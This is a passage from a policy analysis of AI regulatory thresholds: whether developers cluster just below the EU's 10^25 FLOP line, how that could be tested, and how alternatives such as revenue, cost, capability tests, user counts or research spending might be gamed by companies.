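*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, is an example of the first kind. It uses the Commission's hardware formula to estimate the larger model's training compute at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if the chips had run at peak speed throughout, the total would have been only 7.1 × 10^23. The report concludes that neither model belongs in the EU's systemic-risk tier.

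The developer clearly knew about the threshold and checked its models against it. But the larger model's compute is only about 1/22 of the threshold, so the developer would have had little need to make the model smaller to avoid the upper tier, and the report does not give the threshold as a reason for the model's size. The calculation may also be incomplete. The report's title describes the work as continual learning of frontier models, which suggests that the developer started from existing weights. If the total leaves out the compute used to produce those weights, it is not the total that the Commission's rule on reused weights requires.

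A training compute figure close to a threshold is not enough to show that a company was trying to stay below it. The start-up Inflection announced in 2023 that it had trained its Inflection-2 model with 10^25 FLOP, exactly the figure in the EU law that followed in 2024. The company cannot have been responding to duties that did not yet exist, and it may have rounded the figure.

Most other claims about avoidance are predictions. Pistillo and Villalobos, Cohere and Sandra Wachter all explain why developers might want to stay below a compute threshold, but none offers data showing that a developer did so. A decision not to release a model in the EU does not by itself show avoidance either, because the developer might also be worried about privacy law, copyright or the cost of serving European customers.

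### Why the available data cannot settle it

Epoch AI lists about 30 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If the list were complete and its figures exact, and models were spread evenly across the 10^25 line on a logarithmic scale, about 3.4 would fall between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP by chance, and about 5.1 between 10^25 and 1.48 × 10^25.

If every developer in the upper range cut its training run to stay below the line, the lower range would hold about 8.5 models instead of 3.4. A researcher could probably detect that, since chance alone would produce eight or more only about 2% of the time. If half of them did so, the lower range would hold about six. Chance alone would produce six or more about 13% of the time, so with this few models, a researcher could mistake even widespread avoidance for chance.

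Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by precision. "Confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Even a "confident" estimate for a model that used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. In Garicano and colleagues' simulations, much smaller errors were enough to hide the French spike.

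Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. It estimated Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the reported cost of training and one cloud company's prices. If Mistral had paid 20% more for each hour of computing, the estimate would fall to 9.2 × 10^24, below the line.

When developers disclose too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's test scores. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Qwen2.5 used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25. Errors of a factor of 2.2 in either direction would spread a cluster of models at 10^25 FLOP over a range that normally holds about 20 models.

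This method would also miss the developers that are most successful at avoiding the line. It relies on the usual relationship between compute and performance, so it would overestimate the compute used by a developer that got more out of a small training run through distillation. The estimate might be above 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was far below.

Judgement can also affect which models count as below the line, because reasonable estimates of a model's compute can differ. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which implies 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and would put the model below the line. But Epoch AI lists it at 10^25 FLOP, which is not below the line, because the model performs better than Inflection-2 and so presumably used at least as much compute.

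The way researchers search for models can also distort counts near the line. Epoch AI searched specifically for models above 10^25 FLOP, by reviewing the developers with the most chips and the models with the highest scores. It had less reason to look as hard for models at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so a careless comparison could find a shortage just below the line that was caused by the search rather than by developers' choices.

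Regulators cannot yet independently check the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU's AI Act nor the former American executive order established a technical way to verify those figures or confirm that developers had disclosed all relevant training runs.

Finally, the distribution of training compute keeps shifting upward. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about half of GPT-4's estimated compute in 2023, but about 2% of Grok-3's in early 2025. The compute of the largest training runs has grown about 4.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, or 11% in about 25 days. The number of known models above 10^23 FLOP rose from 81 in an early Epoch AI count to at least 324 in May 2025, partly because researchers kept finding more of them. A smooth curve fitted to several years of models would mix periods in which 10^25 FLOP was at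 very different points in the distribution.

### What a convincing test would compare

A researcher would need the training compute figures that providers calculate under the Commission's rules, for models on both sides of the threshold. The AI Office is best placed to get these figures, because most providers must keep technical documentation for it that covers the computing resources used in training. Open-source models below the threshold are exempt from this requirement, but their developers often publish enough for an outsider to estimate training compute.

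The simplest method compares the number of models in two ranges of equal width on a logarithmic scale, such as 7.7 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Without a threshold, about half of the models in the two ranges should fall in the lower one. If that share rose after the duties began, developers might be avoiding the line, but there might also be another cause, such as a chip shortage.

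To separate the two, the researcher could compare developers that sell in the EU with developers that do not. If s is the share of models in the lower range, the estimated effect of the law is

(s_EU, after − s_EU, before) − (s_other, after − s_other, before)

These invented numbers show how it works:

| Developers | Before the duties | After the duties | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling in the EU | 5 of 10 models in the lower range | 12 of 16 | +25 points |
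| Not selling in the EU | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | +12.5 points |

The share rose by 25 percentage points among developers that sell in the EU and by 12.5 points among those that don't. The estimated effect of the law is the difference, 12.5 points.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a developer might respond to the law by keeping a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP out of the EU, which would move the developer from one group to the other. The researcher should therefore group developers by where they sold models before the law. Second, many of the developers that do not sell in the EU are likely to be Chinese, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy, which could hold their training runs below 10^25 FLOP regardless of EU law.

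A careful study would also leave out the transition period between the Act's passage and the first possible fines, or examine it separately for a rush of releases. Developers had about two years to prepare, and could have released a large model early to get the longer deadline for models already on the market. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried about a similar response when it wrote the chip rules, explaining that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

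Another check is to look for clusters below compute levels where no duties begin, such as 10^24 or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If similar clusters appear there, a cluster below 10^25 is weak evidence of avoidance. Most duties in the American laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so if the duties cause avoidance, those developers should cluster below 10^26 operations more than smaller ones do.

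More models would make bunching easier to detect, though probably not before 2028. If half of the developers in the earlier example cut their training runs, a researcher with exact data would need about 60 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP before the excess was twice the usual chance variation. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 84 by the end of 2028, but roughly 30 of those predate the duties, which leaves about 54.

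A regulator does not have to wait that long. It could examine how individual models ended up just below the line, much as Ewens and colleagues examined listed companies' borrowing and payouts. For AI models, the equivalent signs would be a larger model trained on unusually little text, heavy use of a teacher model, or much more computation on each request.

Planning documents would be even more direct evidence. Providers must estimate their compute before a large training run, so one that considered 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and then chose 9.9 × 10^24 may have left a record of the change, and perhaps of the reason for it.

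## Would another yardstick be harder to game than compute?

Training compute has two weaknesses as a threshold. A developer near the threshold can cut compute with little loss of quality, and a developer that distils one model from another can leave most of the computation out of the total. Lawmakers have used or considered other measures, including revenue, training cost, test scores, numbers of users and a company's total spending on AI research. Replacing compute makes sense only if the new measure is harder to game without being much harder to check or less closely tied to danger.

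Arnold and Bernardo (2025) commented on a report for California's governor in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*. They consider compute difficult to circumvent, although they accept that distillation is a real obstacle. They prefer compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer's size.

### Revenue

The American state laws apply most of their duties only to frontier developers with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer cannot get below this line by moving its sales to a subsidiary, because the total includes affiliates. In AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, an affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, whether directly or through intermediaries.

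A laboratory that earns $200 million is therefore over the threshold if its parent company earns $5 billion. If the parent sells enough shares to give up control, only the laboratory's revenue counts. The definition sets no ownership percentage for control, so it would be debatable whether a 40% owner with several board seats has it.

New York's version, as published by the New York State Senate, also treats joint ventures and groups "acting in concert" as a single person. Privately held large frontier developers must list everyone who has owned 5% or more of the company at any time in the past five years. The list could help the state find affiliates, but a company that claims to be below the revenue line does not have to file one.

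Using the previous year's revenue creates a delay. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028, after what may have been its fastest year of growth.

A developer can also postpone income. If it expects to earn $520 million, it can start $30 million of contracts in January instead of December and finish the year at $490 million. The delayed income counts towards the following year, so a growing company can put off crossing the threshold by a year at most.

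Selling through an independent partner might work for longer. Suppose customers pay a cloud company $600 million for access to a model, and the cloud company keeps $180 million and passes $420 million on to the developer. SB 53 does not define "gross revenues", so the developer could argue that only the $420 million is its own. But it would give up $180 million to avoid duties that cost far less, so the arrangement helps only a developer that would have used the partner anyway.

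Revenue is easier to check than compute because auditors and tax inspectors already examine it. Spanish firms still bunched below a revenue threshold, but the marginal firm cut its reported revenue by no more than 7.5%.

### Who gains from a revenue line?

Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make the main case for revenue thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, published by the venture capital firm a16z. They argue that start-ups and large companies both have to train expensive models to compete, so a threshold based on compute or training cost cannot distinguish between them. A company with high revenue has already succeeded in the market and can afford lawyers and auditors.

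The firm invests in start-ups, which a revenue threshold would exempt, and the thresholds it discusses favourably are very high. One is a Texas proposal of $100 billion, 200 times California's threshold. Appenzeller and Perault consider a Colorado proposal of $5 million far too low. They warn that even a young company with substantial revenue can have less to spend on compliance than its revenue suggests, because training costs so much.

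Their argument is about who can afford to comply with regulation, not whose models are dangerous. A laboratory could raise $2 billion from investors and train a model using more than 10^26 operations without earning any revenue. It would have the money to comply, and its model might be dangerous.

Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) advised against general thresholds based on the developer in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the final version of the report for the governor. In a passage quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they warned that small companies, such as DeepSeek in China, can build influential and potentially risky models. They added that such thresholds could also catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

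Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, used the same passage to argue that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size". Their members include large technology companies, which have an interest in seeing smaller rivals regulated too.

SB 53 partly addresses both concerns. A frontier developer below the revenue line still has the lighter duties, and a large company in another industry has no duties unless it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The legislature also acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it may then need to pass another law.

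### Training cost

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis, developers would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A discount from a cloud company that owned part of the developer would therefore not have lowered the figure.

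At the price assumed earlier, $2.50 for an hour on one H100 chip, 10^26 operations cost about $174 million, so every model over the compute line would also have been over the $100 million cost line. If the price fell below about $1.44, developers would reach the compute line before the cost line. At $0.50, a developer could use 2.9 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million.

The bill would also have raised its dollar amounts each year in line with consumer prices, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Developers could therefore have done more training below the line as computing became cheaper and as consumer prices rose.

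The developer would have made its own assessment of the market price, and the only requirement was that the assessment be reasonable. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cost $108 million at an average price of $1.30 an hour and $92 million at $1.10. A developer might defend either average by choosing between short and long rental contracts. The cost test therefore depended on an uncertain price as well as an uncertain compute estimate.

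New York's original RAISE Act added up a developer's compute spending across models, so dividing the budget among several frontier models would not have helped a developer avoid coverage. Cooley explains that a developer was covered once its combined compute spending passed $100 million, provided that one frontier model accounted for over $5 million of it.

Regulators would also have to decide whose costs count. Appenzeller and Perault give the example of a DeepSeek model made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on about a million worked solutions from another model. They estimate that the final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but that counting all of DeepSeek's and Meta's related research would bring the total closer to $1 billion.

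The lower estimate may be too low. At $2.50 an hour, $1,000 pays for enough computation to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 1.4 billion tokens, or 1,400 per solution, and written-out reasoning is often longer than that. Even if the estimate were ten times higher, the two counts would still differ by a factor of 100,000. Almost any distilled model stays below the threshold under the narrow count, but the broad count could put a small developer over it because of money that Meta spent.

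### Capability tests

Tests of what a model can do should track danger better than money or compute does. Arnold and Bernardo call capability evaluations a better proxy for risk and recommend pairing them with compute thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation wants the US government to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and to keep the definition up to date. It notes that the EU's AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, without a fixed figure.

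A test score depends on the tester as well as the model. A tester can give the model one attempt or many, a short or long time to think, and software tools or none. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability.

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.95^n

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a model has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. If the law set the threshold at a 50% success rate, a developer could report this model as below it by allowing 10 attempts instead of 14. The higher figures are the realistic ones for tasks where an attacker can see whether an attempt worked, such as breaking into a computer.

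Evidence from ordinary benchmarks suggests that effort can affect scores greatly. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how far extra computation per request can replace training, and their estimates imply that a tester who allows only brief answers could make a model look as if it had used a hundredth of its training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites a larger figure from OpenAI's Noam Brown, who in 2024 likened the gain from reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Brown was describing his own company's product in a lecture. Effort may also affect results on tests for dangerous abilities differently from results on mathematics problems.

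A developer can stay below a capability threshold just by testing its model poorly, and can still sell the model at full strength, whereas staying below a compute threshold requires training less or training differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability threshold would create "quite perverse incentives" for developers not to investigate their models. Commercial pressure to score well offers limited protection, since a developer can advertise excellent programming scores while making little effort on tests for biological weapons.

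Developers run most of the tests under current rules. California requires large frontier developers to explain how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so each company chooses both the threshold and the test. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they can report that none did. New York uses almost the same wording. In the EU, providers in the systemic-risk tier evaluate their own models, although the European Commission can also run evaluations.

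ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, complains that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that the three leading developers have each abandoned or worked around their own safety commitments.

For now, weak testing rarely frees a developer from these duties, because they depend on compute and revenue. The main exception is an EU provider that asks to leave the upper tier, arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Such a provider benefits from low scores and supplies the evidence itself. If lawmakers based the threshold on capability, every developer near it would be in the same position, unless outsiders ran the tests with a prescribed minimum of attempts, tools and thinking time.

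### Number of users

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists criteria that the European Commission must consider when it designates a model for the systemic-risk tier. They include the model's reach, as well as its size, data, cost and test results. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end users is also a criterion, but the Act gives no figure for it.

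In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a model's reach by the number of people who interact with it directly. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, but someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote does not, because otherwise almost every internet user would count for every major model.

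Each company that offers a model would report monthly how many users sent the model more than a set number of requests. Where users do not register, the company would count IP addresses instead. The regulator would add up the figures for each model across all companies. Röttger and colleagues expect the reporting duty to start at some thousands of users, which would involve hundreds of companies. They suggest that a model's reach might become relevant to systemic risk at millions of users.

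They rejected public data such as download counts and online mentions because these are a poor measure of use, and surveys because people often do not know which version of a model they are using. Only the companies that run the models have data on their use, so a regulator would depend on their reports, as it does for compute.

The hardest users to count are those who reach a model through another company's product. A developer may see one business customer when a million people use that customer's app. Röttger and colleagues would also require the app's operator to report its users, and they expect the resulting double counting to be negligible.

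Few developers would turn customers away to stay below a user threshold, but they could more easily spread them across several models. If the threshold were one million users, a developer with three million could offer four versions of a model and send 750,000 people to each. The Commission's lifecycle rule should prevent this if the versions share one large pre-training run, but not if the developer trained each separately. The threshold of 10,000 business users looks easier to avoid, because a reseller could register once and serve thousands of businesses.

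Reach also measures a different danger than compute does. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with biased or misleading answers, which matter little in one conversation but can shift public opinion across millions. A model does not have to be advanced to cause this harm, which they think is almost certainly happening already. But a model that helps to build a biological weapon could do harm with only one user, and a model used only inside its developer has hardly any users. User numbers therefore work better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one.

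### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball, who criticized compute thresholds, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies. Their sample law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Including planned spending avoids the delay in the revenue test.

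Many ways of lowering a model's counted compute do not lower the developer's total research spending. That spending includes training a teacher model, distilling a student from it and running hundreds of failed experiments. It also includes research on reasoning training and on methods that use more computation per request. To get below a spending threshold, the developer would have to reduce its overall research budget, which would weaken its future models.

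A company could still try to relabel its spending. Improving a chatbot may count as research or as product maintenance, and a company that buys $3 billion of chips has to decide how much of the price to count as this year's spending. The sample definition also covers only work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad, human-like ability, and the developer of a coding model might deny having that aim. Accountants are used to such questions, but answering them takes more judgement than reporting sales.

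Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to divide their research among several legal entities, and point to existing law that deals with this. Courts can hold owners responsible for a company they use as a front. Labour law sometimes treats related businesses as a single employer, and banking law takes account of who controls a group. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that evasion would be easy to notice because so few companies work at the frontier.

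The proposal would also apply the duties to a company as a whole rather than to individual models. A rule about models has to define when a fine-tuned or recombined model counts as new, and developers could exploit that definition. A company could instead report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, however it divides them into models. The duties could also cover risks that no model threshold captures, such as the theft of a secret training method or many small models working together.

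The chief objection is that dangerous models may come from companies that spend much less than $1 billion. Shortly before Ball and Ramakrishnan published, Chayes and colleagues raised this objection to developer-level thresholds in general. Their other objection, about large companies in unrelated industries, is weaker here because only spending on AI counts.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They maintain that the leading companies would still create risks of their own. Falling costs make that spread more likely. If a given ability becomes cheaper to produce every year, a fixed spending threshold covers a smaller share of the developers who can produce it.

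American officials are considering another company-level approach, a self-regulatory organisation for AI. In the model Lawfare describes, the organisation's rules would legally bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. The government would still have to define "frontier developer", so companies near the edge of the definition would have the same reason to stay outside it.

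### Requiring both measures or either

Lawmakers can combine two measures with "and", so that the duties apply only to a developer above both lines, or with "or", so that one is enough. Let a be the cost of staying below one line and b the cost of staying below the other. For a developer that would otherwise be above both, the cost of avoiding the duties is

- with "and": the smaller of a and b
- with "or": at least the larger of a and b, and at most a + b

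A hypothetical developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, faces compliance costs of $1.7 million, and would lose $20 million by cutting its research budget below a spending threshold. By the earlier formula, stopping the run at 10^25 FLOP would cost it about $320,000. If the law applies only to developers above both thresholds, the developer trims the run and saves about $1.4 million. If exceeding either threshold is enough, the developer would have to get below both to avoid the law, which would cost at least $20 million, so it complies.

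SB 1047 used "and" for compute and cost, and the state laws use it for compute and revenue. An exemption for small businesses, which Arnold and Bernardo suggest considering, has the same effect, because a developer must then be above the main line and also not small. The attraction of "and" is that it spares companies that lawmakers never meant to regulate, as four invented companies show:

| Company | Largest model trained (operations) | Yearly revenue | Above both lines | Above at least one |
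|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developer | 2 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with a large model | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | No | Yes |
| Technology company with a distilled model | 4 × 10^25 | $20 billion | No | Yes |
| Supermarket chain with a small model | 10^22 | $20 billion | No | Yes |

If the law joined the two tests with "or", it would also cover the start-up and the distilled model, but it would have to cover the supermarket chain too. Pairing compute with spending on AI research would avoid most of that problem, since a supermarket chain is unlikely to spend $1 billion a year developing general AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both kinds of combination without choosing between them.

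Arnold and Bernardo favour a compute filter followed by a capability test. If the full duties depend on the test result, a model must meet both conditions before those duties apply. A developer could then escape them by using slightly less training compute or by testing the model weakly. Independent testing would prevent the second tactic but not the first.

The EU's rules come closer to an "or" test, because the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP for its abilities or reach. A developer that uses 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to distil a powerful student model is below the threshold, but the model could still be designated. This possibility discourages avoidance only if developers expect the Commission to use its power.

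## How have rule-makers designed around bunching, and has it worked?

Lawmakers in other fields have tried to stop companies from clustering below a threshold by measuring size over several years, adding up linked activities, forbidding avoidance and reducing the jump in duties at the threshold. The EU's AI Act uses some of these methods, but relies more on the European Commission's power to judge the model itself rather than only its compute total. Economists have measured the effects of only a few of these methods, so the argument for most of them is based on how they change companies' incentives.

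### Measuring size over several years

Companies can easily prepare for a single measurement. Some listed American companies released bad news in the quarter when their share value was measured, and a bank measured at year-end can sell assets in December and buy them back in January.

France's PACTE law of 2019 makes bunching harder. Since January 2020, many size-based duties have begun only once a firm has been at or above the threshold for five calendar years in a row. This rule does not cover works councils, whose wider powers still depend on 12 consecutive months with at least 50 employees. The law also merged many older thresholds into three, at 11, 50 and 250 employees.

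The delay lowers the cost of growing past the threshold. If a firm discounts future costs at 10% a year, a permanent yearly cost that starts in five years has a present value 38% lower than one that starts now. For small costs, the range of firms that stop at a threshold grows with the square root of the cost, so the delay should shrink that range by about a fifth.

However, one year below the threshold restarts the count. A firm with 55 employees can avoid the duties indefinitely by dropping to 49 in one year out of every five, or reporting that it has. Many French firms under-declared their size before the reform, and they would now need to do so less often.

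The reform's full effect is still hard to measure. A firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 would have faced the delayed duties only from 2025, and the pandemic disrupted hiring at the start of that period.

A five-year wait would make little sense for AI. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer could increase its compute about 2,000-fold before any duties began. Averaging would not work either, because a single model's training compute is a running total.

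The American revenue threshold is better suited to averaging. If California used a three-year average, a developer that postponed $30 million of revenue would lower its measured revenue by only $10 million. But if a company's revenue doubles every year, its three-year average is 58% of its latest annual revenue, so the company would cross the $500 million threshold about nine months later than under the current rule.

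### Adding up linked acts

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer with $18,000 could try to avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,000, so banks must add up the deposits they know one person made in a day. Since 1986 it has also been a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report, even if the money came from a legal source.

The ban depends on the customer's purpose, which has complicated enforcement. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had paid a casino debt with cheques bought from several banks for less than $10,000 each. The government had not proved that he knew splitting the money was illegal. Congress removed the requirement to prove such knowledge later that year.

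The law has also hurt people who had done nothing else wrong. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which the IRS had seized money over split deposits, and found that most of the money came from legal sources. For example, a shopkeeper whose insurance covers only $10,000 of cash has an innocent reason to deposit $9,000 at a time.

A ban on splitting up AI training to avoid a threshold would face the same difficulty, because developers have other reasons to train in stages. The EU's rules add up the compute used for linked training stages and for producing reused weights, whatever the reason for the split. The American rule on affiliates' revenue also applies regardless of motive.

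Automatic rules like these work only for the links that lawmakers anticipated. The EU's rules do not clearly cover cases where several companies modify a model in turn, or where a developer uses each model to write training data for the next.

### Forbidding avoidance

A general ban on avoiding thresholds can cover methods that lawmakers did not foresee. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, sets thresholds of 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, along with a test of the company's financial size. Article 13 forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get below these thresholds. The Commission can still regulate a company that does so.

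Apple, for example, told the Commission that Safari was three separate browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the iPhone version exceeded the thresholds. In September 2023 the Commission decided that all three were a single service.

The Commission accepted that the iPad's operating system was separate from the iPhone's and had too few end users to meet the threshold. In April 2024, after an investigation of almost eight months, it applied the rules to the iPad system anyway. The system had eleven times as many business users as the threshold required, and its number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to rise. The Commission relied on its power to assess a service's importance and did not have to prove that Apple had tried to avoid the rules.

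American merger law requires regulators to disregard any arrangement used to avoid notification. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million to settle charges that they had used a shell company to delay notifying regulators of a $6.1 billion sale. The rule allowed the authorities to act, but the penalty was less than 0.1% of the sale price.

The AI Act has no anti-avoidance clause for general-purpose models. Such a clause could help the Commission act against a developer that trains a series of models, each just below 10^25 FLOP and each on data generated by the previous one. The Commission would still have to show that the developer chose this method to avoid the threshold, which could be hard because distillation also saves money.

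### Making the jump smaller

Lawmakers can also spread the duties over several lines, so that crossing any one of them costs less. In the earlier example, compliance cost a tenth of the compute needed to reach 10^25 FLOP, and developers planning up to 1.48 times the line stopped there. Suppose lawmakers moved half of the duties to a second line at 2 × 10^25 FLOP:

| Design | Planned runs that stop at a line (FLOP) | Largest cut |
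|---|---|---|
| All duties at 10^25 | 1 to 1.48 × 10^25 | 32% |
| Half at 10^25, half at 2 × 10^25 | 1 to 1.33 × 10^25, and 2 to 2.46 × 10^25 | 25% and 19% |

If developers' plans are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, about a quarter more developers stop short with two thresholds than with one. But each gives up less, and their combined loss falls by about a third. A regulator would therefore prefer two thresholds if it cares more about limiting the combined loss than about how many developers bunch.

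Evidence from other industries supports both halves of this trade-off. Carmakers bunched at many of the steps in the American fuel-economy tax, but listed companies did not bunch at the $700 million line when it affected little more than their filing deadlines.

A threshold that required only a short notice to the regulator might likewise cause little bunching. If the EU set such a threshold at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the AI Office would learn of most models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. It now hears only from providers that expect to cross 10^25.

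The American state laws already use steps, first for compute and then for revenue. The EU's step at 10^25 FLOP is larger, but the European Commission has softened it for some newcomers, who have the strongest incentive to stay below it. In its guidelines, the Commission promises "particular consideration" to providers that had no model in the systemic-risk tier on the market before August 2025.

The Commission also offers providers an easier way to comply, which is to sign a code of practice. The AI Office then concentrates on whether they follow it. Providers that do not sign must explain how their own measures meet the law, and may receive more requests for information.

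### A line that providers can contest

The EU's presumption makes the jump in obligations at 10^25 FLOP less certain, because a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so providers just above it should have the best chance of succeeding. These providers would otherwise have the most reason to cut their training runs.

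Their chances should also improve over time, because the Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve.

Contesting the classification also burdens the provider, which must comply in the meantime and offer arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, the provider can see a draft of the decision, consult the file and respond. Even after accepting them, the Commission can designate the model later, and the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

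### Notification before training ends

Providers must estimate their compute before the large pre-training run, so the two weeks they have to notify the Commission can start months before a model is finished.

Erben and colleagues, whose outside study for the Joint Research Centre does not represent the Commission's views, examined when a developer can know its total:

| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
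|---|---|---|
| Planning the computing cluster | 3–12 months before training | Approximate size and the most compute available |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Rough size and amount of data |
| Small test runs | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and better estimates |
| Committing the chips | Up to 2 weeks before | Final plan |
| End of training | 2–6 months after the start | Actual total |

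They consider it most practical for developers to give a first notice when they commit the chips, then report again when training ends and when the model is final. They warn that this timetable will work less well if developers move to continuous training, in which compute accumulates without a clear start or end.

Requiring early notice makes a large run harder to hide but does little to prevent bunching. A developer that plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in January and reduces it to 9.9 × 10^24 in March, before committing the chips, may never have to notify anyone.

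A provider takes a larger risk if it should notify the Commission and doesn't. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the Commission act when it learns of a model that its provider has not reported. According to the guidelines, the duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, in addition to any fine.

### Designating a model below the line

The European Commission's main tool against bunching is designation, which can bring a model into the upper tier whatever its compute total. In its FAQ on the Act, the Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools, which are among the criteria in Annex XIII, can be decisive. These criteria are useful for designating a distilled model that has little counted compute but can complete long tasks on its own.

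Unlike a provider that fails to notify, a provider designated under Annex XIII has to comply only from the day the Commission informs it, so it keeps whatever it saved by not complying before then. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

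The Act's wording may give the Commission a further argument, because a model belongs in the upper tier if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the compute line only creates a presumption that they do. On a strict reading, an equally capable model of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would belong there without any designation. But the FAQ says the Commission does not expect providers below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model. This gives developers certainty, but it also makes staying below the line a safer way to avoid the duties.

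A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to models that may belong in the upper tier. DATUREX's *Recital 113*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble, describes these "qualified alerts" as an addition to the office's own monitoring. The Commission could designate models from August 2025 but appointed the panel only in June 2026, so for the first ten months it had to find candidates without the panel's alerts.

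The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the line by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 23 November and mentions neither a designation nor a qualified alert. As of April, the FAQ named no designated model either. *Article 52*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models in the upper tier while respecting trade secrets. A complete list would let outsiders check for such designations.

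### How much designation would have to be used

Designation and the right to contest both shrink the jump at the line. Let p be the chance that the Commission designates a model just below the line, and q the chance that it releases a model just above. If F is the cost of the duties, crossing the line raises a developer's expected cost by

(1 − p − q) × F

This ignores the cost of arguing the case and of complying while the Commission decides. With F again equal to a tenth of the compute cost at the line, the earlier formula gives these results:

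| Chance of designation below, p | Chance of release above, q | Largest planned run that stops at the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.48 times the line |
| 10% | 0 | 1.45 times |
| 20% | 30% | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 40% | 1.14 times |

Occasional designations would therefore do little to reduce bunching. If developers expected the Commission to designate one in ten of the models just below the threshold, almost as many would stop there as if the power did not exist. To eliminate most bunching, the Commission would have to decide nearly every case close to the threshold on its merits, which would defeat the purpose of having a numerical threshold.

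The threat should matter more for a model that is clearly more capable than its compute would suggest. A developer that distils a student model to match the best models on the market has to expect the AI Office to notice.

### Moving the line

The Act allows the Commission to move the 10^25 threshold or add benchmarks and other indicators to it, for reasons that include better training methods and more efficient hardware. Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on what it is for.

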